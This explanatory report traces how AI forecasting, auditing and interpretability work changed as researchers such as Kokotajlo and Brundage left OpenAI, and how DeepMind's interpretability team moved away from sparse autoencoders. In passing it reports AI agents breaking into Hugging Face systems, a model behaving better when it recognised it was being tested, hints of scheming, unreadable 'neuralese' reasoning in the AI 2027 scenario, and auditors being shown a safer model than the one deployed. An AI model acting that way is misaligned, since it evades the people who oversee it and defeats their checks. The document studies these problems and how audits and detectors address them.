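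In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander joked that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed the exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports in 2022, not in 2024 as Kokotajlo had predicted. AI became good at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, three years earlier than he expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not appear. Alexander was working with Kokotajlo by then, but Collier was also impressed. Kokotajlo told her that he had probably been wrong about propaganda and had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories. He also thought he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

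### Two years at OpenAI

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022 as a governance researcher, and he worked on scenario planning, according to the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit he now runs. He told Goldman that the plan at the time was for people in the industry to study the long-term risks of AGI and get companies to commit voluntarily to a response if their models crossed dangerous thresholds. Lawmakers could then use the results as a template. He saw OpenAI's opposition to the California bill SB 1047 as in some sense a betrayal of this plan.

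Kokotajlo did not publish the sequel to his scenario while he was at OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten reports that he was limited in how much he could speculate publicly. He also told Goldman that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish.

However, when he announced *AI 2027* (2025), he wrote that he had meant to continue his earlier forecast past 2026, all the way to AGI, but "chickened out". He stopped a year before OpenAI hired him, so the company's restrictions can explain only the later part of the delay.

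Kokotajlo began thinking about leaving before the board crisis of November 2023, and he regrets not leaving then. He doesn't regret joining, because he learned useful things and thinks he probably made a positive difference.

### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. His team included Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had run an AI policy group; and Romeo Dean, who specialised in hardware. Alexander volunteered to help with the writing.

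They published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, and the better agents this produces speed it up further. AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. Kokotajlo told Collier that the method was very similar to the one he had used in 2021. The biggest addition was a mathematical model of when AI would reach milestones.

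### How the forecasts work

The project first based its forecasts on METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI system's 80 percent time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the system completes 80 percent of the time. The forecasters estimate how quickly this horizon doubles and how long it must be before AI can automate coding. Since December 2025 they have called this milestone Automated Coder, which a company reaches when it would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

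In the simplest version, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed:

wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

Suppose AI can reliably do tasks that take a person two hours, and needs to do tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The length of the tasks it can do has to grow a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings. That would take 40 months if each doubling takes 4 months, or 55 months if each takes 5.5.

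In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In this example, the two changes would shorten the wait from about 64 months to 40.

The full model also allows for AI doing some of the research. If the first half of those 40 months of progress happens at the normal pace and AI then doubles the pace, the second half takes 10 months instead of 20, and the total falls to 30. In the full model, the pace rises continuously, because each improvement in AI brings the next one a little sooner.

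By August 2026 the forecasters had lost some confidence in time horizons, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI's help. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that the gain above 1 grows exponentially:

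wait = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's best guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time of the gain | Wait from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
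|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8.5 months | About May 2027 |
| 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 5 months (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 8 months | 34 months | June 2029 |

The two shortest doubling times come from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. At face value, the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. Correcting for an unusually strong model, Mythos Preview, lengthens that to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because other researchers he respects thought growth was slower.

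The forecast also depends on the starting uplift. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. With a starting uplift of 1.2 and a doubling time of five months, an Automated Coder would arrive in May 2029, a year later than in Kokotajlo's version.

The project also tried a method based on AI companies' revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him almost the same date. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but he chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing views.

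### The criticism of the model

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. Much of it concerned the shape of the curve. The forecasters had put a lot of weight on the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10 percent less time than the previous one. In the example above, this would shorten the ten doublings from 40 months to 26.

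A curve like this also has a strange property. If the first doubling takes four months, all the later ones together take a finite time:

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months

On this curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever it was at the start. By then the curve has passed whatever horizon an Automated Coder needs, whether that is a year or a million years. titotal thought the forecasters had too little reason to rely on such a curve, and pointed out that many others fit the past data.

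The forecasters accepted the second point entirely. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they defended the curve and said they should have given it more weight than the original 45 percent. They argued that an AI system better than people at everything could do any task a person can, however long it takes, so its time horizon would be infinite, and an ordinary exponential curve never reaches infinity. They also thought a flawed model combined with judgement was better than judgement alone.

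Their argument is a good reason to expect the doublings to speed up at some point, if anyone builds such a system. But it doesn't show when the speedup will start or how sharp it will be, and the forecast depends on both. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a critic of the project's later model found that changing only the speedup parameter, one of 33, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

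titotal had also found a bug that made the forecast nine months too early, and the project paid titotal $500. It paid another critic, Peter Johnson, the same amount. Fixing everything the two had pointed out, along with a few smaller problems, moved the median date in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's inputs. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to 30. A 30 percent chance was still enough to make the scenario worth taking seriously, but the original model had clearly given its authors too much confidence in 2027.

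### From 2027 to 2029 and back

Kokotajlo did not rely entirely on the model. In February 2024, while still at OpenAI, he gave 2027 as his median year for AGI. By the time *AI 2027* came out, he had moved it to 2028, and in the August after its release he moved it to the end of 2029. Some newspapers later reported these changes as a retreat from the scenario. AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles contained substantial errors.

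AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. A major reason was that the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could automate coding fully. In 2026 their dates moved earlier again:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
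| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row concerns a harder milestone, which a company reaches when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that this would happen before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

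Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They found that its models' benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

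Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November. When they kept only the model's runs that matched the new figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

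Several of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the new dates had moved in the right direction but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent.

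*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that, on real work there, AI could handle only much shorter tasks than the forecasts implied. At OpenAI, the length of those tasks also grew more slowly between June and October than it does in *AI 2027*. This objection is serious because benchmarks mostly contain tidy tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's benchmark progress has clearly accelerated, but it is much less certain that AI will replace the company's researchers next year.

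### What he lost and gained by leaving

Kokotajlo can get most of what goes into his forecasts without working at a lab. METR publishes time horizons, Epoch AI publishes an index of general ability, and AI companies' revenue is widely reported. To estimate how much AI speeds up work inside a lab, he has combined METR's study with Anthropic's published survey and a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Their results differ widely. The survey put the uplift at 4, while Greenblatt estimated 1.7 for AI research as a whole. *AI 2027* also drew on "experience at OpenAI", but that experience becomes less useful every year.

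November's surprise gives some idea of the information Kokotajlo lacks outside the labs. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Employees who used the most capable one reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Those numbers may well be exaggerated, but a forecaster inside Anthropic would have seen them before METR published its findings and could have changed his dates sooner.

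Staying at OpenAI would have helped Kokotajlo less, since he would have seen only OpenAI's progress. He had also heard warnings from researchers at AI companies who expected automated AI research sooner than the project did, but the project gave their claims little weight in its April update. Mowshowitz asked why forecasters had needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their pace. Some of the error therefore came from how the project judged the evidence it had.

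In return, Kokotajlo can publish what he likes. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, which calls on the United States and China to temporarily pause frontier AI research. OpenAI would probably not have let a governance researcher publish that in 2023. In Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, he said the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion. By November, though, he and his colleagues were calling it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier development, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted him as saying he was "scared, sad, and angry". Policy recommendations make up more of his work than they did in 2021, although he already hoped to influence legislation when he joined OpenAI.

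He is also still interested in whether people can read an AI system's reasoning. His 2021 scenario includes notes that models write to themselves, as well as researchers who ask models whether they are aligned and set traps to detect deception. In *AI 2027*, a fateful decision is to let AI reason in "neuralese", a form that people can't read. The project team hopes that real researchers who face the same choice will remember how the story ended. He is now outside the labs and uses a story to address the people who build these systems.

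Kokotajlo's question and basic method have stayed much the same since 2021, although he now also has an elaborate model. His audience has changed most. He first wrote for a small community of people worried about AI, then worked partly for colleagues at OpenAI, and now writes for the public and governments. The employer explanation fits this change well, but his old employer matters more than his new one, because leaving OpenAI removed the limits on what he could say. Those limits don't explain why his original forecast stopped at 2026, since he wasn't under them then. When he finally published the sequel, he pointed out another difference, that he now had a team.

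## Miles Brundage and the AGI Readiness team: policy research outside industry

Miles Brundage, like Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI partly because he wanted to publish more freely. He led the AGI Readiness team, which studied how well OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for more capable AI. Policy research takes hardly any compute, so losing a lab's compute can't explain much about what he and his colleagues did next. But they could lose other things a lab provides, such as inside information, executives' attention and a team that values an unusual subject.

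### Why Brundage left

Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, first as a policy researcher and then as head of policy research. His teams started the programme in which outside experts try to make OpenAI's models misbehave. They also led work on the first few system cards, the documents in which OpenAI describes a model's risks and how it tested them. By October 2024 he was advising executives and the board.

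*Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, which Brundage published that month, gives several reasons for his decision. He had no time for some research topics he thought important. OpenAI had also become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he wanted to. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's rules, but the limits had become too much for him. Fortune (2024) reported this as a complaint about increasingly restrictive limits, which is a little stronger than what he wrote.

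He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen that way. He was sure working at OpenAI had affected his judgement somewhat, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He had already told OpenAI's leaders much of what he thought they should do, and he believed he could do more from outside to prepare the rest of the world. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most, but none concerned compute.

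Obsolete's *End of an Era* suggested that Brundage was more frustrated than he admitted. It quoted a commenter who doubted that he had run out of things to tell OpenAI's executives, and who concluded that they weren't listening. It also raised the possibility that he kept his criticism mild so that safety-minded people would still join the company. This is plausible, since he encouraged most people to work there and OpenAI had just offered to support his next project. Even if he left out some complaints, his later work fits the reasons he gave.

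Brundage expected to lose access to some information about the state of the art, but he thought enough was public to show that policymakers should act quickly. He also saw no large gap between the models inside labs and those on sale. That gap may be wider now, since the effect of Anthropic's unreleased models surprised Kokotajlo's team in the autumn of 2026. If it is, policymakers have even more reason to act quickly.

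He also thought policy research was more likely than safety and security work to benefit from being done outside a company. Other researchers can often check an experiment by repeating it, but someone who proposes how strictly a government should regulate AI companies is asking readers to trust her judgement, and they have less reason to if one of those companies pays her. Brundage pointed out that people often dismiss industry warnings about rapid AI progress as hype. He still wanted some people inside OpenAI to argue for good policies, and he valued independent safety research too.

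### Six topics, two years later

Brundage named six topics he wanted to work on. He had published on all of them before or during his time at OpenAI, and he expected to concentrate on one or two after a period of exploration. By late 2026, most of his public work concerned independent audits of AI companies, through the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank he co-founded in 2025.

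| Topic in October 2024 | Related work by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assessing and forecasting AI progress | He advises Epoch AI, and AVERI studies how to judge the quality of tests |
| Regulating the safety and security of frontier AI | His main work, through AVERI |
| Economic impacts of AI | Outside AVERI's mission |
| Speeding up beneficial uses of AI | Indirect, since he argues that audits would let people use AI with more confidence |
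| Compute governance, or rules for AI chips and who uses them | Part of the auditing plan, in which auditors would check what companies do with their chips |
| "AI grand strategy", or how humanity as a whole should handle AI | Part of the auditing plan, which includes audits strict enough to verify a treaty |

He may still be working on the topics AVERI doesn't cover. MATS's *Miles Brundage (Miles)* also lists him as a senior fellow at the Institute for Progress and a member of an AI governance forum at another Washington think tank, and he could pursue those topics in either role.

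### From a 2020 report to AVERI

Brundage's interest in audits goes back at least to 2020, when he was at OpenAI and co-wrote the report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. It proposed third-party audits as one way for AI developers to make claims that other people can check. It also connected audits to the danger of an arms race, because a company that can't tell whether its rivals are being careful has a reason to be less careful itself.

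His 2024 list of topics includes the same concern. Under the topic of regulation, he wanted to know how a company could show that its AI was safe without giving away valuable or dangerous secrets. He compared this to arms control, in which countries struggle to prove they are keeping an agreement without revealing their weapons. The selection explanation fits his choice of subject well, because he had proposed audits more than four years before he left.

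AVERI launched in January 2026. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), Brundage said his years at OpenAI had taught him that companies "kind of write their own rules" about working with outside experts. He said AVERI did not want to conduct audits itself and expected accounting firms, testing firms and startups to do most of them. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage made an exception for pilot projects that show an audit is possible. AVERI also builds tools. One of its researchers, Sean McGregor, has published a method for scoring the quality of AI benchmarks. Auditors could apply it to a company's private tests without revealing their contents.

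Brundage's audience has changed more than the question he studies. At OpenAI, he advised the company's leaders. He now also tries to persuade legislators, insurers and investors to demand audits.

### What an auditor would have to see

AVERI's launch coincided with *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a long paper by 48 authors. The paper proposes that outside experts with access to confidential information check companies' safety and security claims. It recommends that auditors examine whole companies as well as single models, because a company can cause harm with a model it never sells. It also describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

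Suppose a company promises never to release a model that could help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, and says its latest model passed the tests. At AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks prompting several versions of the model, with the safety filters on and off. She can find out whether standard methods bring out the dangerous ability, but she mostly has to believe what the company says about how it trained the model.

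An AAL-2 audit takes months. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, reads the records of its decision to release the model, and checks that customers are getting the model she examined. If the company ran ten tests and reported the three best results, she has a good chance of noticing. At AAL-3, she can examine every model and follow major training runs as they happen. AAL-4 is for cases where the company may be trying to deceive her.

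| Level | Usual length | What the auditor has to see | What she could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model through an interface, plus some internal documents | Undisclosed models, or staff who ignore written policies | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training records and data, safety documents, and staff from several departments | Problems in areas she didn't sample, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
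| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models' weights, training data, internal messages about safety, and any relevant employee | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus chips, data centres and tamper-evident records of computing | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

At the higher levels, auditors also have to account for a company's compute, in order to detect models that it trained in secret. An invented company with 100,000 H100 chips shows how exact the accounts have to be:

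100,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days = 72 million chip-hours a month

If auditors can match 95 percent of this to work the company has declared, 3.6 million chip-hours remain unexplained. That is about 8 percent of the rough estimate for training GPT-5 given earlier, so the company could not have secretly trained such a model in a month. But it could easily have fine-tuned a dangerous version of a model it already had. Over a year, the unexplained 5 percent would be about 43 million chip-hours, nearly enough to train a model like GPT-5.

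Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed a related difficulty, the "Volkswagen problem", in an interview for Lawfare. Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and ran the engines more cleanly during them. An AI company could similarly show auditors a safer model than the one it uses, which is why the higher levels involve continuous monitoring and short-notice inspections.

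In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought companies could already manage AAL-1 and might be ready for AAL-2 by mid-2026. They were much less sure about AAL-3 and AAL-4, which they thought possible in 2027 if large investments began soon.

### Access as the subject of the research

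Most of the researchers in the earlier sections work with whatever access they have, while Brundage studies how outsiders could get more. In 2024 he was content to argue from public information, but the auditing paper argues that public information is not enough to tell whether a company keeps its promises. The two positions are compatible because showing that AI is advancing quickly takes less evidence than showing that a particular company is careful.

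Losing his own inside view may have made this question feel more pressing, but he was already asking it while he still had that view.

AVERI's first notable experiment dealt with a basic problem of access. If an evaluator sends her questions to a company's model in the usual way, the company could read them and train a later model to answer them well. If the company gives her the model's weights instead, she could leak them. In August 2026 Google DeepMind and AVERI tried to avoid both risks with a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the company that runs the machine. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe the aim, and MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains the details:

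1. Google and AVERI agreed on the programs that would run in the enclave.
2. The hardware produced evidence that the enclave was running those programs and no others.
3. Google sent in the encrypted weights of a Gemini model, and AVERI sent in encrypted questions.
4. The model answered the questions inside the enclave.
5. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report.

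The questions came from an unused set belonging to MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined, a nonprofit, wrote the PySyft software, which Anthropic and the British institute had tried in 2024 on GPT-2, a model whose weights were already public. The new pilot was the first to protect secrets that both sides wanted to keep.

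The designers put the slowdown at under 5 percent, so the method should need little extra compute. They found that legal agreements and code reviews were a bigger burden. But AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's services signed the evidence about what the enclave was running, so AVERI still had to trust the company it was testing. The test also used only the cheapest model in its family, which fitted on one chip.

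Neither organisation published a safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is. The pilot kept the evaluator's questions secret, but AVERI saw only the model's answers, much as an AAL-1 auditor would, and got no deeper view of the company.

Companies can still limit what outside reviewers investigate. When METR reviewed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, MINT Lab reports, the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. Knowing how it arose might be the most useful information for preventing another incident. METR's researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises for the review, far less than the months an AAL-2 audit requires.

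Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access to people more than data. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. The AALs partly meet this objection because they include staff interviews from the start. However, Chiodo also warns that auditors who work alongside employees may become too friendly to criticise them, which would make the audit less independent.

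### Who pays

AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch and was aiming for $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, according to Kahn. The full amount comes to about $460,000 per person per year for all costs, which leaves little for large experiments. The funders include Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures and the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, and none provides a majority of the funding.

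AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts donations from their other employees and free API credit from the companies. When Brundage left OpenAI, the company offered his next organisation money, API credit and early access to models, without any right to review its publications in return. AVERI's later refusal of cash is good evidence that independence matters to him, because it means giving up funding.

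The policy doesn't remove every financial interest. One funder, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance against AI risks and would benefit if more AI companies had audits. Employees who donate may also own shares in the companies that AVERI wants others to audit.

A bigger worry is who will pay the auditors. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares AI auditors to the agencies that rated packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings and could go to a more lenient agency if they disliked one. Scholl was criticising a plan by Fathom under which AI companies would gain some protection from lawsuits by choosing among licensed auditors. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has already heard evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's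 *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

Brundage and colleagues largely share this concern. They want someone other than the audited company to pay for AAL-3 audits, and Brundage has suggested that companies could pay into a common fund or pay for auditors they don't choose. Both ideas would make it harder for a company to pick an auditor likely to give it a favourable verdict, though neither would stop auditors from becoming careless.

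The question is becoming urgent because governments have begun to require audits. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries. AVERI endorsed the bill, which an OpenAI employee might have found hard to do, though the endorsement may not have affected the outcome.

### Rosie Campbell and Cullen O'Keefe

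When OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team, it moved the team's economic researchers, who had been a sub-team until shortly before, under its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The other members went to different teams, and Brundage helped transfer some projects to Joshua Achiam's new Mission Alignment team.

Rosie Campbell, like Richard Ngo, left soon after the team closed. She had joined OpenAI in 2021 to help set up safety rules for its API, then moved to Brundage's policy research team, where she worked on tests for dangerous abilities, the governance of AI agents, and digital sentience (whether an AI system could have experiences). In her farewell message, she said she was glad OpenAI had supported such neglected and slightly weird research but could no longer see a place for it at the company.

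Campbell had therefore lost the means to continue her work before she left, but she lacked a team rather than computing power. The employer explanation fits her departure best, because OpenAI decided which research it would support. It fits her later work less well, since she kept working on much of the same subject. When she left, she was considering AI sentience, cooperation with AI systems that have goals of their own, and the limits of testing. In 2025 she became managing director of Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the possible sentience and welfare of AI systems. Her new job was mostly about a subject that had been one part of her work at OpenAI.

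Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer, had already left OpenAI in the spring of 2024. By January 2026 he was at the Institute for Law and AI, according to the author list of *Frontier AI Auditing*. His best-known idea is "law-following AI", which he proposed in 2022 while still at OpenAI. The threat of prison may deter a person from committing fraud for her boss, but it doesn't deter an AI agent, so O'Keefe wants developers to build agents that refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. He and three co-authors developed the idea in a 2025 law review article.

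O'Keefe kept his question and method, neither of which had depended on a lab. He now works among legal researchers, but OpenAI had not stopped him from publishing the original idea, so leaving changed his work less than it changed Brundage's. O'Keefe and Steven Adler, another of Brundage's former colleagues, are both listed as authors on the auditing paper, though not everyone listed necessarily agrees with every claim.

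## Comparison groups: researchers who stayed, and scientists in general

OpenAI closed Rosie Campbell's team before she resigned, so her work began to change while she was still there. Researchers who stay at the labs also change their agendas for other reasons, sometimes as much as those who leave. Looking only at the leavers will therefore tend to attribute to their departure some changes that would have happened anyway.

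### DeepMind's interpretability team and sparse autoencoders

The clearest example is Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool for making a model's activations readable. Its two main goals, according to a Google DeepMind progress update, were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In March 2025 the team announced that it was cutting back on this work.

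A single activation usually means little, because it contributes to many concepts. An SAE is a small extra network that takes the activations at one layer, a list of several thousand numbers, and rewrites them using a much larger set of features, often more than 100,000. Only a few features are active at once, and the SAE tries to rebuild the original list from those few. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, such as violence or a question mark, so a researcher can see what the model is representing.

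Nobody has a list of the concepts a model actually uses, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues couldn't check their SAEs against one. Instead, they tested whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, recognising harmful requests from users. They worked with Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models.

The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

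score = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + w₃ × a₃ + …

Training on labelled examples sets the weights so that harmful prompts get high scores. A probe like this can use every activation, so it might rely on coincidences in its training data. Smith and colleagues expected a detector built from a few SAE features to avoid this and to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts and turned others into harmless ones that still looked dangerous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless requests that had not appeared in training. The main score was the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would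 score 1.

| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Perfect (1.0) | Almost perfect (0.999) |
| One SAE feature | Much worse, even on the training data | Worse, though the best came close in some cases |
| About 20 SAE features | Almost perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the activations as the SAE rebuilt them | Almost perfect | 0.04 to 0.05 below the ordinary linear probe |

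The last row suggests that the SAEs were losing information. If the score falls from 0.999 to 0.951, the detector ranks about one pair in 20 in the wrong order instead of one in 1,000. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap between SAE detectors and the linear probe.

The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two sets of prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and similar clues before the final comparison, and removing them probably made the linear probe look better.

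They didn't think this one experiment justified a change of direction, but other groups had also reported disappointing results, including on making models forget things and steering their behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on many datasets. The SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement.

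Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the inference, arguing that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into readable concepts might not produce a better detector. He therefore thought the experiment was more informative about the limits of interpretability in general than about SAEs. Smith and colleagues partly agreed, since they were no longer sure that an ideal SAE should perform better. But for deciding how the team should spend its time, the fact that SAEs kept losing to methods that needed few resources mattered more than the reason. Later evidence also supports the decision. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known true features, and SAEs recovered only 9 percent of them.

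### From understanding models to fixing problems

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how, by the end of 2025, the team had pivoted away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. A project now usually starts with a goal for future models and a "proxy task", a measurable problem in today's models that should indicate progress toward the goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first. They can still explore out of curiosity, but only for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, before they look for a task to test what they think they have learned.

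The team's main example comes from Anthropic, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses it to explain the change. On the company's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it did. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a pattern linked to this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better.

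Google DeepMind gives two reasons for the change. Models had become more interesting to study because they showed hints of scheming and other behaviour that earlier ones lacked. The team was also disappointed by progress in the field, including its own. It had judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations from a few features, but never worked out what a given level of accuracy would make possible.

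The new approach has a drawback. Scientists often can't tell in advance what a discovery will be good for, so a project that needs a measurable result soon may never make that discovery. The team accepts that complete reverse-engineering might still work with enough time, but considers it one of several possible approaches.

The team changed both its research question and its method, while its audience stayed much the same. This was a bigger change than Daniel Johnson or Rishub Jain made after leaving DeepMind, and the team made it while it still had DeepMind's compute and model access. The belief explanation fits well because the researchers published their old belief, the experiment that undermined it and what they did next.

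The case also shows how easy it is to misread why researchers change direction after leaving a lab. Training SAEs takes a lot of compute upfront, while linear probes need almost none. If the team had left DeepMind in January 2025 and made the same switch in March, losing access to compute would have seemed the obvious cause.

### OpenAI's rearranged teams

At OpenAI, the company's decisions seem to have mattered more than researchers' experiments. In September 2024 Sam Altman announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The following month it took over some of the AGI Readiness team's projects. In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had broken up this team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere in the company. Any project transferred from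 AGI Readiness had therefore lost its new team after about 16 months.

Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist, a job he described as serving the same mission (Panda, 2026, *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*). He held it only briefly and had left the company by August (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*).

The employer explanation fits the end of the Mission Alignment team, but this case is weaker evidence about research agendas than DeepMind's. The team existed to promote a mission, so it may not have had a research agenda like Superalignment's. People who transfer to another team also don't always change what they work on.

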